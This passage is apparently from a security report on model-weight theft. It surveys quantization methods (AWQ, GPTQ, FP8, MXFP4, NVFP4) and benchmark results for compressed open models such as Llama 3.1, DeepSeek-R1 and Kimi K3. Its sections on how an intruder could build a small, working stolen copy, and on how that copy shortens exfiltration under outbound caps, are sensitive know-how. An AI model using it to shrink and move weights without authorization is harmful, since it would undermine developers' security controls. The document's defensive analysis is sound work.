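The finished model can usually divide the activations by s as part of the preceding operation, so the multipliers add almost nothing to the file size or running time. An AWQ copy is therefore about the same size as a GPTQ copy. *Exploring the Trade-Offs* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) lists both 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 405B at 202.5 GB, excluding the scales, compared with 810 GB for the original.

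### Results on Llama 2 and other models

Lin and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 2, with one scale per 128 weights. The table again shows WikiText perplexity, and its GPTQ figures are for the version with act-order.

| Weights | 7B, 4-bit | 7B, 3-bit | 70B, 4-bit | 70B, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 5.47 | 5.47 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Plain rounding | 5.73 | 6.66 | 3.46 | 3.98 |
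| GPTQ | 5.63 | 6.42 | 3.43 | 3.86 |
| AWQ | 5.60 | 6.24 | 3.41 | 3.74 |

AWQ came first in every column, but its margins at 4 bits were tiny, and even plain rounding did well on the 70-billion-parameter model. AWQ also worked on Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, whose perplexity rose from 5.94 to 6.05 at 4 bits and to 6.52 at 3 bits.

The methods differed more on some tasks. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the original CodeLlama 7B solved 38.5 percent at the first attempt. The 4-bit copy made with AWQ solved 40.6 percent, compared with 37.5 percent for the copy made with plain rounding and 32.0 percent for the one made with GPTQ.

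AWQ and GPTQ can also work together. At 2 bits, the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model had a perplexity of 28.15 with GPTQ alone and 25.70 with both methods. The combined result is still about twice the original model's 12.47.

Lin and colleagues also ran the 4-bit Llama 2 13B at 33 tokens per second on a laptop GPU with 8 GB of memory, which is too little to hold even the 7B model at 16 bits.

### Less dependence on calibration text

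AWQ uses very little information from its calibration data, mainly the average activation in each channel. GPTQ also uses how inputs vary together, which takes more text to estimate and depends more on the kind of text. In a test on 3-bit OPT-6.7B, AWQ reached better perplexity with 16 passages of calibration text than GPTQ with 192.

Lin and colleagues then calibrated the same model on one kind of text and tested it on another, using medical abstracts from PubMed and corporate emails from Enron.

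| Calibration text | Test text | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | PubMed | 32.48 | 32.56 |
| Enron | PubMed | 34.81 | 33.16 |
| Enron | Enron | 45.52 | 44.57 |
| PubMed | Enron | 50.41 | 45.07 |

The wrong text raised AWQ's perplexity by 0.5 to 0.6 and GPTQ's by 2.3 to 4.9.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) independently found the same pattern. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, they quantized a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to 3 bits, calibrating first on Wikipedia text and then on worked math problems. The math problems raised AWQ's average score by 1.8 points and GPTQ's by 9.8. The same channels had large activations on both kinds of text, although the activations differed in other ways. This likely explains the pattern, because AWQ uses the text mostly to identify the large channels, and almost any text is enough for that.

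Despite its robustness, AWQ scored lower than GPTQ with the math text in that experiment, 34.6 compared with 38.1. The original model scored 48.7.

The choice of calibration text can still affect accuracy. Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, found that task performance varied substantially with the calibration data across several compression methods. *LLMC* (2024), a benchmark of quantization tools, reports that shuffling the tokens in the calibration text noticeably lowers accuracy. However, ordinary, coherent text is easy to find.

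### AWQ and GPTQ in later tests

Later comparisons disagree about whether AWQ or GPTQ is better. Lee and colleagues tested models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and usually found AWQ ahead. On the harder of their two test collections, Llama 3.1 70B scored 40.6 at 16 bits, 40.4 with AWQ and between 38.8 and 40.0 with GPTQ, depending on the software. The 405-billion-parameter model was an exception: its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 76.2 to 47.5 with AWQ but only to 72.9 with GPTQ. Its other AWQ scores barely changed, so a drop this large could come from a fault in that particular copy.

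Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They found the two methods nearly tied on academic tests, but on chat and coding tasks GPTQ led by 2.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.8 points for the 70B model. Dan Alistarh co-wrote both this paper and the GPTQ paper. Kurtić and colleagues attribute the result partly to giving GPTQ better clipping and calibration data than earlier comparisons did. This is plausible because GPTQ depends heavily on its calibration data.

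The quantization settings may matter as much as the method. *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (2025) reports a perplexity of 8.55 for a 4-bit AWQ copy of Qwen3-32B, compared with 7.86 for GPTQ and 7.60 for the original. *SINQ* (2025) reports 7.79 for a 20 GB AWQ copy of what appears, from its size, to be the same model. On Llama 3.1 8B, *AWP* (2025) reports a much lower perplexity for AWQ than for GPTQ, 6.64 compared with 9.95.

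Liu and colleagues found that each method did better on two of the four 4-bit models they compared, and they recommended AWQ because it is faster to apply and less sensitive to its calibration data. The choice makes little difference to a defender, because both methods usually produce a good 4-bit copy of a large model, and the copies are equally small.

### Newer methods, with and without calibration data

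Some newer methods improve slightly on AWQ. *AWP*, which refines the rounded weights over several passes, lowers the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B from AWQ's 6.64 to 6.55 at 4 bits and from 8.14 to 8.06 at 3 bits. At 2 bits, all three methods in that comparison fail.

Other methods use no calibration data. *SINQ* and *DualQuant* (Salmani, Sharify and Mostafa, 2026) both calculate a second set of scales, one per column, from the weights alone. The figures below, from *DualQuant*, are WikiText perplexities for 4-bit integers with one scale per 64 weights.

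| Method | Needs calibration data | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | | 6.15 | 7.54 |
| Plain rounding | No | 6.67 | 7.93 |
| AWQ | Yes | 6.50 | 7.72 |
| GPTQ | Yes | 6.44 | 7.73 |
| SINQ | No | 6.57 | 7.76 |
| DualQuant | No | 6.55 | 7.88 |

SINQ comes within 0.07 of AWQ on both models. Salmani and colleagues argue that large weights and large activations tend to occur in the same channels, so the weights alone partly indicate which channels are important. Lin and colleagues' control experiment is evidence against this, and the gain may come mostly from smaller rounding errors overall.

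Calibration data is becoming less necessary at 3 bits as well. In *CafeQ*, Sun, Benton and colleagues (2025) raised the average test score of a 3-bit Gemma 2 9B from 52.0 to 60.6 without calibration data, and they describe their method as comparable to GPTQ.

### Why withholding calibration data is a weak control

Locking away a developer's training data and calibration sets would hardly slow down an insider or intruder who can already read the weights and wants to make an unauthorized compact copy. AWQ needs only a few passages of text for calibration, and public text is good enough. Lin and colleagues took theirs from the Pile, an open dataset, and Kurtić and colleagues used another public collection after random tokens gave poor results with 4-bit GPTQ.

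The model being quantized can also generate the calibration text. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (2024) found that calibrating on a model's own output gives results at least comparable to those from real data. The model that Liu and colleagues were quantizing generated their math text. Someone with the weights and enough hardware to run them can therefore produce calibration data that the developer can't withhold.

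Someone with no calibration text could still use SINQ or plain rounding, which degraded the Qwen models above only slightly at 4 bits. A developer may have good reasons to keep its data private, but it shouldn't rely on that to protect the weights. As with GPTQ, it should restrict permission to read the full set of weights and to write large files.

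## FP8 conversion and models released at eight or four bits

FP8 conversion is the simplest common way to shrink a model. It scales and rounds the weights so that each takes one byte instead of two, which usually does little damage to the model. GPTQ and AWQ exist because plain rounding to 4 bits can do noticeable damage. Several developers now publish models with weights already at 8 or 4 bits.

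### Range and precision in FP8

*FP8-LM* (2023), a paper on training models in FP8, describes the choice between the format's two versions, E4M3 and E5M2, as a trade-off between range and precision.

| | E4M3 | E5M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest positive value | 0.002 | 0.000015 |
| Largest value | 448 | 57,344 |
| Values between one power of two and the next | 8 | 4 |
| Largest rounding error, except near zero | 6% | 11% |

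Compact copies generally use E4M3, because a scale can make up for its narrower range. Micikevicius and colleagues raised E4M3's maximum from 240 to 448 by leaving out the codes for infinity.

The largest of the four weights in the earlier rounding example has an absolute value of 0.70. To convert them to FP8, the software multiplies all four by 448/0.70 = 640 and rounds each result to the nearest E4M3 value. It divides the rounded values by 640 when the model runs.

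| Weight | Weight × 640 | Nearest E4M3 value | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 76.8 | 80 | 0.125 |
| −0.70 | −448 | −448 | −0.70 |
| 0.33 | 211.2 | 208 | 0.325 |
| 0.07 | 44.8 | 44 | 0.069 |

The largest error is 0.005, compared with 0.03 for 4-bit integers. FP8 also handles outliers well, because its steps are finer for small numbers than for large ones. If −0.70 were −7.0, the multiplier would fall to 64, and the other three weights would decode to 0.117, 0.344 and 0.070. With 4-bit integers, the same outlier turned all three into zero. Even 8-bit integers, whose steps are all the same size, would store 0.07 as 0.055.

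Micikevicius and colleagues saw the same advantage in whole models. They converted the weights and activations of three GPT-3 models to each 8-bit format and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Parameters | 16-bit original | 8-bit integers | E4M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 19.01 | 28.37 | 19.43 |
| 1.3 billion | 10.19 | 12.74 | 10.29 |
| 6.7 billion | 8.51 | 10.29 | 8.41 |

### Scales for matrices, rows and blocks

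One scale can cover a whole weight matrix (per-tensor scaling), a single row (per-row scaling) or a rectangular block. As in 4-bit schemes, having each scale cover fewer weights limits the effect of outliers, and the extra scales take up almost no space. A 16,384 × 16,384 matrix needs 16,384 scales, whether each one covers a row or a block of 128 × 128 weights. At 32 bits each, they add about 0.002 bits per weight.

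However, finer scales can slow the model down. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) measured the speed of matrix multiplication on an H100. For matrices with about 4,000 rows and columns, the GPU reached 1,099 trillion operations per second with per-tensor scales but only 362 trillion with per-row scales. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on DeepSeek's hardware experience, reports that GPUs lose time moving partial results to apply the scales and recommends that chip makers build this step into the hardware.

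### Static and dynamic scales for activations

Weights don't change once training ends, so the software can calculate a scale from the largest value in each matrix, row or block and store it in the file. Activations are different for every request. With static scaling, the developer measures them in advance on calibration data and stores a fixed scale. If a later request produces larger values, the software clips them. With dynamic scaling, the GPU calculates the scale from the largest activation while the model is running. This takes some extra time but needs no calibration data. A model can also combine FP8 weights with 16-bit activations, which need no scales.

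FP8 conversion needs calibration data only to set static activation scales, not to convert the weights. Neural Magic, a company that Red Hat later bought, used 512 sequences of chat text when it converted Llama 3.1 405B with per-tensor scales. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a paper on reasoning models derived from Llama, describes software that converts 16-bit weights from the training system to FP8 as it loads them, with dynamic scales for each token's activations. In that project, text generation was 1.8 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16.

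### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Its 405 billion parameters take up 810 GB at two bytes each, but a server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of memory. Dell Technologies' *Running Llama 3.1 405B models on Dell PowerEdge XE9680* therefore describes running the 16-bit version on two such servers. Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes the same arrangement, with 16 GPUs in two machines and a slower connection between the machines than inside them. According to Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), the company converted the model to FP8 so that it could run on one server.

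Each layer of the model has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Meta converted most of the weights and activations in these parts, which account for about half of the computing time. It left the attention weights and all of the first and last layers at 16 bits.

These exceptions add a lot to the file size. Collabnix's *Llama 3.1 405B 70B 8B with multilinguality and long context* lists the FP8 model at 405 GB, which assumes one byte per parameter. But according to a comparison posted on Red Hat AI's page for Neural Magic's copy, the published files contain 410 billion parameters, and Meta converted 325 billion of them. At one byte for each converted parameter and two for each of the remaining 85 billion, Meta's version takes up about 495 GB. That leaves about 145 GB free on the eight-GPU server, and Collabnix estimates that a single conversation of 128,000 tokens needs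 123 GB of working memory.

Meta left some layers unconverted to protect quality, but Neural Magic converted 406 billion of the 410 billion parameters and saved a further 80 GB. In the comparison, its copy kept 99.9 percent of the original's test performance. A defender therefore can't treat the size of a developer's own quantized copy as the minimum, because someone else could convert the layers the developer left alone and apparently lose very little quality.

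Meta also found that tokens that are hard to predict, such as dates, can produce very large activations. The dynamic scaling factor then grows to cover them, and many ordinary activations become too small for FP8 and round to zero. Meta solved this by capping the scaling factor at 1,200. It also used per-row scales for both weights and activations because they worked better than per-tensor scales.

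Without any of these precautions, the FP8 model often scored as well as the BF16 version on standard benchmarks, but without the cap it occasionally produced corrupted responses. So Meta generated 100,000 responses with each version and scored them with a reward model, which rates the quality of answers. The two sets of scores had nearly the same distribution, and Meta concluded that its conversion had very little effect on the responses. This is a better check than a few benchmark averages, although a reward model might also miss rare failures.

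vLLM (2024) tested the published FP8 file on the GSM8K math problems and measured 95.4 percent, compared with Meta's official 96.8 percent for the BF16 model. Its software also runs the file on eight A100s, an older GPU that can't do arithmetic in FP8. The hardware doesn't need to support a compact format directly, as long as the software can convert the numbers back.

### MXFP4 and NVFP4

The 4-bit floating-point formats apply the same idea with far fewer codes. MXFP4 and NVFP4 use one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, which gives the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. With so few codes, each scale can cover only a small block.

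*QATFactory* (2026), a paper on software for low-bit training, explains how the two formats differ. MXFP4 averages 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight because each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. NVFP4 averages 4.5 bits because each block of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scale, which can take values between powers of two. NVFP4 also adds one scale for the whole matrix.

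For the four example weights, MXFP4 uses a scale of 0.125, while NVFP4 can use one close to 0.70/6, or 0.117. The table shows the decoded values alongside those from the earlier 4-bit integer example.

| Weight | INT4 | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.75 | −0.70 |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.35 |
| 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.063 | 0.058 |

MXFP4 stores the largest weight, 0.70, with an error because no power-of-two scale maps it exactly to one of the format's codes. NVFP4 avoids this error but uses a quarter of a bit more per weight.

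Because of the overhead, neither format shrinks a 16-bit model by a full factor of four. NVIDIA reports a reduction of about 3.5 times for its NVFP4 copy of Llama 3.1 405B, which would make the file about 230 GB.

### DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking

The models below came from their developers at 8 or 4 bits.

| Model | Parameters | Format of most weights | File size | GPUs needed for the weights |
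|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | FP8 | At least 671 GB | Eight H200s |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | MXFP4 | 65 GB | One with 80 GB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | INT4 | 594 GB | Eight with 80 GB |

DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* says that no earlier large open-source model had done this. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that each group of 128 activations and each 128 × 128 block of weights has its own scale. Some parts stayed at higher precision because rounding harms them more. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists the embedding, the output head, the routers, the normalization steps and the core attention calculation.

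Adding up FP8 products was also difficult, because the GPU's FP8 circuits keep running totals at limited precision and each output sums thousands of products. DeepSeek's software moved the partial totals into 32-bit storage after every 128 terms. The company tested the whole method on models with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it on V3. The training loss, which measures prediction error, stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with BF16.

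At 8 bits, V3 is slightly too large for eight H100s, which hold 640 GB in total, but it fits on eight H200s, which hold 1,128 GB.

OpenAI applied MXFP4 to the experts during gpt-oss's post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, has 20.9 billion parameters in a 12.8 GiB file and runs on systems with 16 GB of memory. It averages about 5.3 bits per parameter, compared with about 4.5 for the larger model, because the parts left at 16 bits make up a larger share of its parameters.

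Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training to produce the 4-bit weights of Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. This method simulates the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it. *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* explains that reasoning models write very long outputs and that ordinary quantization often substantially degrades them. The company therefore trained the experts with 4-bit integer weights during post-training, which roughly doubled generation speed. All its published benchmark results come from the 4-bit version, which is the one people download.

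The programmer Simon Willison noted that Kimi K2 Thinking was 594 GB, while the earlier Kimi K2 was 1.03 TB. Eight 80 GB GPUs can hold the newer model, with only 46 GB left for conversations. NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* lists the H100 generation and the newer Blackwell chips as supported hardware.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

By 2026, 4-bit weights had become a normal release format for the largest open models. The sizes of the 4-bit models in this table are calculated from the parameter counts, and they are minimums because some parts of each model use more than four bits.

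| Model | Parameters | Published weights | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | MXFP4 experts, mostly FP8 elsewhere | At least 850 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | MXFP4 experts, mostly FP8 elsewhere | At least 151 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 4-bit weights | At least 500 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | MXFP4 | At least 1.49 TB |
| K2-Horizon (largest model) | 375 billion | BF16, plus an NVFP4 copy | 758 GB in BF16 |

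According to its model card, DeepSeek published the base versions of both V4 models in FP8 and the finished versions with 4-bit experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, to train the 4-bit experts, the software kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights. At each step, it rounded the expert weights to MXFP4, converted the results to FP8 for the calculations, and applied the resulting corrections to the master copy.

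The conversion from MXFP4 to FP8 loses no information. The FP8 format, E4M3, has two more exponent bits than the 4-bit format, enough to absorb the separate scales of the small blocks as long as those scales don't differ too much. DeepSeek checked that its weights met this condition.

Moonshot AI also used 4-bit weights for its 2026 models. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4* describes the official K2.6 release as having 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Moonshot AI lists K3 with MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations. According to NVIDIA's page for K3, the low-bit training began with supervised fine-tuning, an early stage of post-training.

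*InfiX-V1* (2026) gives two reasons for starting so early. Quantizing a model only at deployment may make it worse, and most of the computing time in reinforcement learning goes to generating practice answers, which is faster with 4-bit weights. DeepSeek also generated its practice answers with the actual 4-bit weights, so that the model behaved the same in training as in deployment.

Developers still publish 16-bit originals. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a release that includes BF16 weights and an NVFP4 copy. The developers compared NVFP4 versions that had the same 4-bit weights but different activation formats. The average score on three tests fell by 0.74 points with 4-bit activations and hardly at all with 8-bit ones. They chose 4-bit activations anyway, because Blackwell GPUs do fast FP4 arithmetic only when both the weights and the activations are in that format. The weights take the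 same memory with either activation format.

### When the compact copy is the production file

If a company serves a model at 16 bits, a 4-bit copy exists only if somebody makes one. The company can watch for conversion jobs, restrict who may run them and delete the results. These controls help little when the company already serves the model at 4 bits, because the compact copy is then the normal production file. The company has to send that file to every group of servers that answers requests, and an intruder who reaches one of these copies doesn't have to quantize anything.

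The compact copy may also exist well before release. In DeepSeek's and InfiX-V1's method, the machines that generate practice answers during training run on 4-bit weights. There is also a 32-bit master copy, which would take up about 6.4 TB for V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters. It is useful for further training but is not needed to run the model. Security rules that give the strictest protection to the full-precision files would therefore give weaker protection to the file that is easiest to steal and use.

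It is unclear how far this applies to the most capable closed models, because their developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly do not disclose the number formats they use to serve them. The open releases make 4-bit serving plausible, and gpt-oss shows that OpenAI knows how to do it, but neither establishes which format any particular closed product uses. For a closed model with an assumed one trillion parameters, an outsider can only give a range, from about 530 GB in MXFP4 to 2 TB at 16 bits. The developer knows the format and should use the real file size in its calculations.

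### Counting the saving only once

Quantizing a model to 4 bits cuts its size fourfold only if the original uses 16 bits per parameter. Kimi K2's published file already used about 8, so moving to K2 Thinking's 4-bit experts reduced the size by only 42 percent. Red Hat's figure of a 75 percent reduction for its 4-bit copy of Kimi K2 makes sense only if measured against a 16-bit version, which would be twice the size of the file Moonshot AI released.

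The error is more serious with a file that is already at 4 bits. Dividing K2 Thinking's 594 GB by four would give 149 GB, or about 1.2 bits per parameter. No method covered so far preserves a model's quality at that size. Ordinary quantization works because a 16-bit original stores each weight more precisely than the model needs. A model trained for 4-bit weights already lacks most of that spare precision, so removing more bits reduces quality more.

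People shrink these files further, but by much less than a factor of four. *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF*, by the Hugging Face user ubergarm, lists a 544 GiB version of K2 Thinking that keeps about 4.5 bits per parameter, and smaller versions at 485, 459 and 388 GiB. The 388 GiB version (about 417 GB) keeps roughly 3.2 bits per parameter and is 30 percent smaller than the official file. QuantTrio's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* cuts K3's experts from 4 bits to 2.5 so that the model fits on one server with eight H200s. Both are usable downloads, but neither is evidence that a further cut leaves quality unchanged.

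Applying the fourfold saving a second time also makes estimates of transfer time too short. At 1 Mbit/s, the official K2 Thinking file takes 55 days to transfer and the 417 GB version takes 39. Someone who made this mistake would expect 14 days, and might set an outbound cap much lower than the evidence supports.

Converting a 4-bit model does not always make it smaller. NVIDIA converted K3's experts from MXFP4 to NVFP4, a format for its own chips, without calibration data. The conversion raised the experts' average from 4.25 to 4.5 bits per weight, so NVIDIA's 1.6 TB copy saves little or no space.

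The opposite mistake is possible when software expands a 4-bit model into a larger format. DeepSeek-V4's conversion to FP8 loses nothing, so an FP8 file of its experts contains the same information as the 4-bit file and could in principle be converted back to 4 bits without loss. To avoid both errors, a defender can multiply the total number of parameters by the bits per parameter of the smallest copy that still works well, whatever format the file on disk uses.

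## How much ability a quantized copy keeps: DeepSeek-R1 and later open models

DeepSeek-R1 let outsiders compress a near-frontier model and measure how much ability it lost. DeepSeek released this reasoning model as a free download in January 2025, when it rivaled OpenAI's o1. The official weights take up about 671 GB in FP8, so tests of smaller copies measure the loss relative to an eight-bit model rather than a sixteen-bit one.

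### R1 from eight bits to under three

*Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares the official model with four smaller copies on nine benchmarks. The benchmarks cover math, science, programming and general knowledge, and two are in Chinese. The table includes AIME, a math competition for strong high-school students, and LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Sizes here are converted to GB from the paper's binary units.

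| Version of R1 | Bits per parameter | Size | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official FP8 | 8 | 671 GB | 77.5 | 69.6 | 64.2 | 83.5 |
| Standard 4-bit | 4.82 | 405 GB | 75.4 | 70.0 | 62.4 | 82.7 |
| Standard 3-bit | 3.81 | 320 GB | 72.5 | 65.8 | 62.0 | 81.4 |
| Mixed 3-bit | 3.59 | 302 GB | 75.4 | 69.0 | 63.2 | 83.0 |
| Mixed 2-bit | 2.70 | 228 GB | 75.8 | 68.9 | 61.4 | 82.6 |

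The 4-bit copy lost less than one point on average. AIME has only 30 questions, and even with eight attempts at each, the scores had standard deviations of 3 to 6 points, so the differences in that column mean little.

The two mixed copies did better than the standard 3-bit copy despite being smaller, because they use more bits for some parts of the model than for others. Zhao and colleagues designed the mixed 3-bit version, which gives extra bits to the parts that seem most sensitive. It also beat the standard 3-bit version on DeepSeek-V3 and its March 2025 update, V3-0324.

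The standard 2-bit method cut V3's average score from 70.1 to 61.5 and its AIME score from 38.3 to 15.4, even though it averages 2.91 bits per parameter, more than the mixed 2-bit copy of R1. One likely reason is that it stores most of the attention weights at 2 or 3 bits, whereas the mixed copy keeps them at 4 or 6. But the two copies come from different models, and R1's long reasoning may also help it correct its own mistakes.

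### The 1.58-bit version

The mixed 2-bit copy came from Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and fine-tuning models. Unsloth's *Run DeepSeek R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit* (2025) describes three even smaller versions. Unsloth lists the smallest at 131 GB, with an average of 1.58 bits per parameter. If that size is in binary units, as it appears to be for the mixed 2-bit copy, the file is actually about 141 GB and averages about 1.7 bits. Either way, it is roughly 80 percent smaller than the official one.

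Unsloth reached this size by compressing most of the expert weights very heavily and sparing almost everything else.

| Part of the model | Share of weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Most expert weights | About 88% | About 1.5 |
| Attention | Under 5% | 4 or 6 |
| Shared experts, which process every token | 1.5% | 6 |
| First three layers, which have no separate experts | 0.5% | 4 or 6 |
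| Routers and normalization | Very small | 32 |

Unsloth also gave more bits to the down-projections in the first three to six expert layers. Each expert multiplies two intermediate results, which can produce very large numbers, and the down-projection then scales them back. Rounding errors at that step do more harm than elsewhere, especially early in the model.

The evidence that this version works is thin. Unsloth gave each copy a single prompt, which asked for a version of the game Flappy Bird in Python, ran it three times and scored the programs on ten criteria. The average scores out of 10 were:

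| Method | 131–133 GB | 149–158 GB | 175–183 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision | 6.9 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Nearly the same precision throughout | 0 | 1.7 | 6.2 |

The test shows that the choice of layers matters. When every layer had the same precision, the smallest copy repeated phrases endlessly and produced no program. But the test is weak evidence of how much of R1's ability survived, because Unsloth listed no score for the original model and one game is a tiny sample of what R1 can do.

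The detailed results also look worse than the average of 6.9. According to Unsloth's *DeepSeek-R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit*, none of the three programs from the 131 GB copy ran as written. Each had an error in a line that set the score, such as "score =B4". Unsloth says this copy occasionally gets about one token in 8,000 wrong, and suggests a sampling setting that should reduce the problem. At that rate, a 32,000-token answer would contain about four errors. A person can fix an error like this in a short program, but such errors could derail an agent that works unattended for hours.

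The quantized copy needs much less hardware than the original. Unsloth says it fits on two 80 GB GPUs and generates about 14 tokens per second for a single user.

Unsloth later ran a better test on DeepSeek-V3.1. Unsloth used Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, with the model's reasoning mode off:

| Original | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
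| 71.6 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 68.4 | 65.8 | 55.7 |

The loss grows slowly as precision drops to 2 bits, then jumps. The 1-bit copy still scored about as well as the uncompressed V3-0324, at 55.1.

Unsloth has since made a 594 GB copy of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It is 62 percent smaller than the official 4-bit release, and its most likely next token matches the original's about 79 percent of the time. An 861 GB version matches about 90 percent of the time. These figures don't translate directly into task scores, because a different token is often just as good.

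### Eight bits

Eight-bit copies keep almost all of the original model's ability. Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, comparing BF16 with FP8, 8-bit integers and 4-bit integers. In FP8, the three models kept between 99.3 and 101.2 percent of the original's average score on two collections of academic tests (scores above 100 percent are noise).

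When Kurtić and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 8-bit integers, the 70B and 405B models lost 2 to 3 percent on the harder collection. They suggest that rounding the activations caused the loss, since 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations did about as well. Someone who only wants a smaller file doesn't need to round the activations.

### Four bits

At 4 bits, losses on ordinary tests are usually small but easier to find. The table shows three tests from Kurtić and colleagues' study. HumanEval consists of short programming problems, and RULER tests how well a model uses long inputs. Kurtić and colleagues did not run RULER on the 405B model because of the cost.

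| Model | Format | Harder academic tests | HumanEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BF16 | 27.6 | 67.3 | 82.8 |
| | 4-bit | 26.5 | 67.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BF16 | 41.7 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| | 4-bit | 40.6 | 80.5 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | BF16 | 48.7 | 86.8 | – |
| | 4-bit | 48.2 | 85.1 | – |

RULER's inputs range from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, so an average score can hide a loss that occurs only on the longest inputs. That is a good reason to analyze number format and input length together, as *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) does.

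Reasoning models also lose little ability when quantized. Liu and colleagues tested models trained to reason on R1's outputs. The best 4-bit copy of the 32-billion-parameter version lost an average of 0.8 points across five math, science and programming benchmarks.

Agents are harder to assess because a final score can hide many mistakes along the way. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had quantized models handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. No model's final score changed significantly at 4 bits. But in the telecom tasks, the share of Gemma-4-31B's calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent. Its success rate fell only from 66.7 to 65.4 percent, because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation and the agent usually recovered. When the researchers counted only successes with at most two failed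 calls, the gap between the original and the 4-bit copy grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

Error rates rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task, and Qwen-3.6-27B was unaffected. Errors of this kind would probably slow a thief down more than they would limit what the thief could do with the model, since an agent that can retry will often succeed anyway. They matter more where a single wrong action could expose or ruin the work.

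Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also found changes in behavior without a statistically significant loss of accuracy. They gave coding agents competition problems and let them run and revise their programs. At 16 bits, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running it. With AWQ, it solved none without running code and 25 after running it. However, the test was too hard to detect small losses. The largest model solved 13.9 percent of the problems at 16 bits and about 11 percent at 4 bits, which could be a real loss.

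*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit models lost 1 to 3 percent on planning workflows and using tools, but 10 to 15 percent on real-world applications.

Small studies of this kind can also give contradictory results depending on how they count success. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) tested how well two small models recover when a tool temporarily fails. With one prompt, the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.5 points higher than the 8-bit copy under one scoring method and 28.3 points lower under another.

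### Three and two bits

Below 4 bits, results depend heavily on the method and the task. Liu and colleagues call 3-bit weights risky for reasoning models. The best 3-bit copy of the 32-billion-parameter model they tested lost 3.2 points on average, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version lost more than 10.

The damage is clearest on long agent tasks. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) compares many copies of Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE and Terminal Bench. DeepSWE has 113 software engineering tasks that take an agent about 150 tool calls each, and Terminal Bench is a set of command-line tasks. The figures below are percentages of the 16-bit original's result. Unsloth ran the tests in the first six rows, and Kim ran the rest.

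| Copy | Bits per parameter | DeepSWE tasks solved | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth | 3.80 | 93% | 96% |
| GSQ-RCO | 3.50 | 88% | 93% |
| GSQ-RCO | 3.00 | 63% | 87% |
| Unsloth | 2.85 | 72% | 90% |
| Unsloth | 2.50 | 54% | 75% |
| Unsloth | 2.27 | 32% | 69% |
| NariQ | 3.00 | 107% | 102% |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 105% | 96% |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 75% | 84% |

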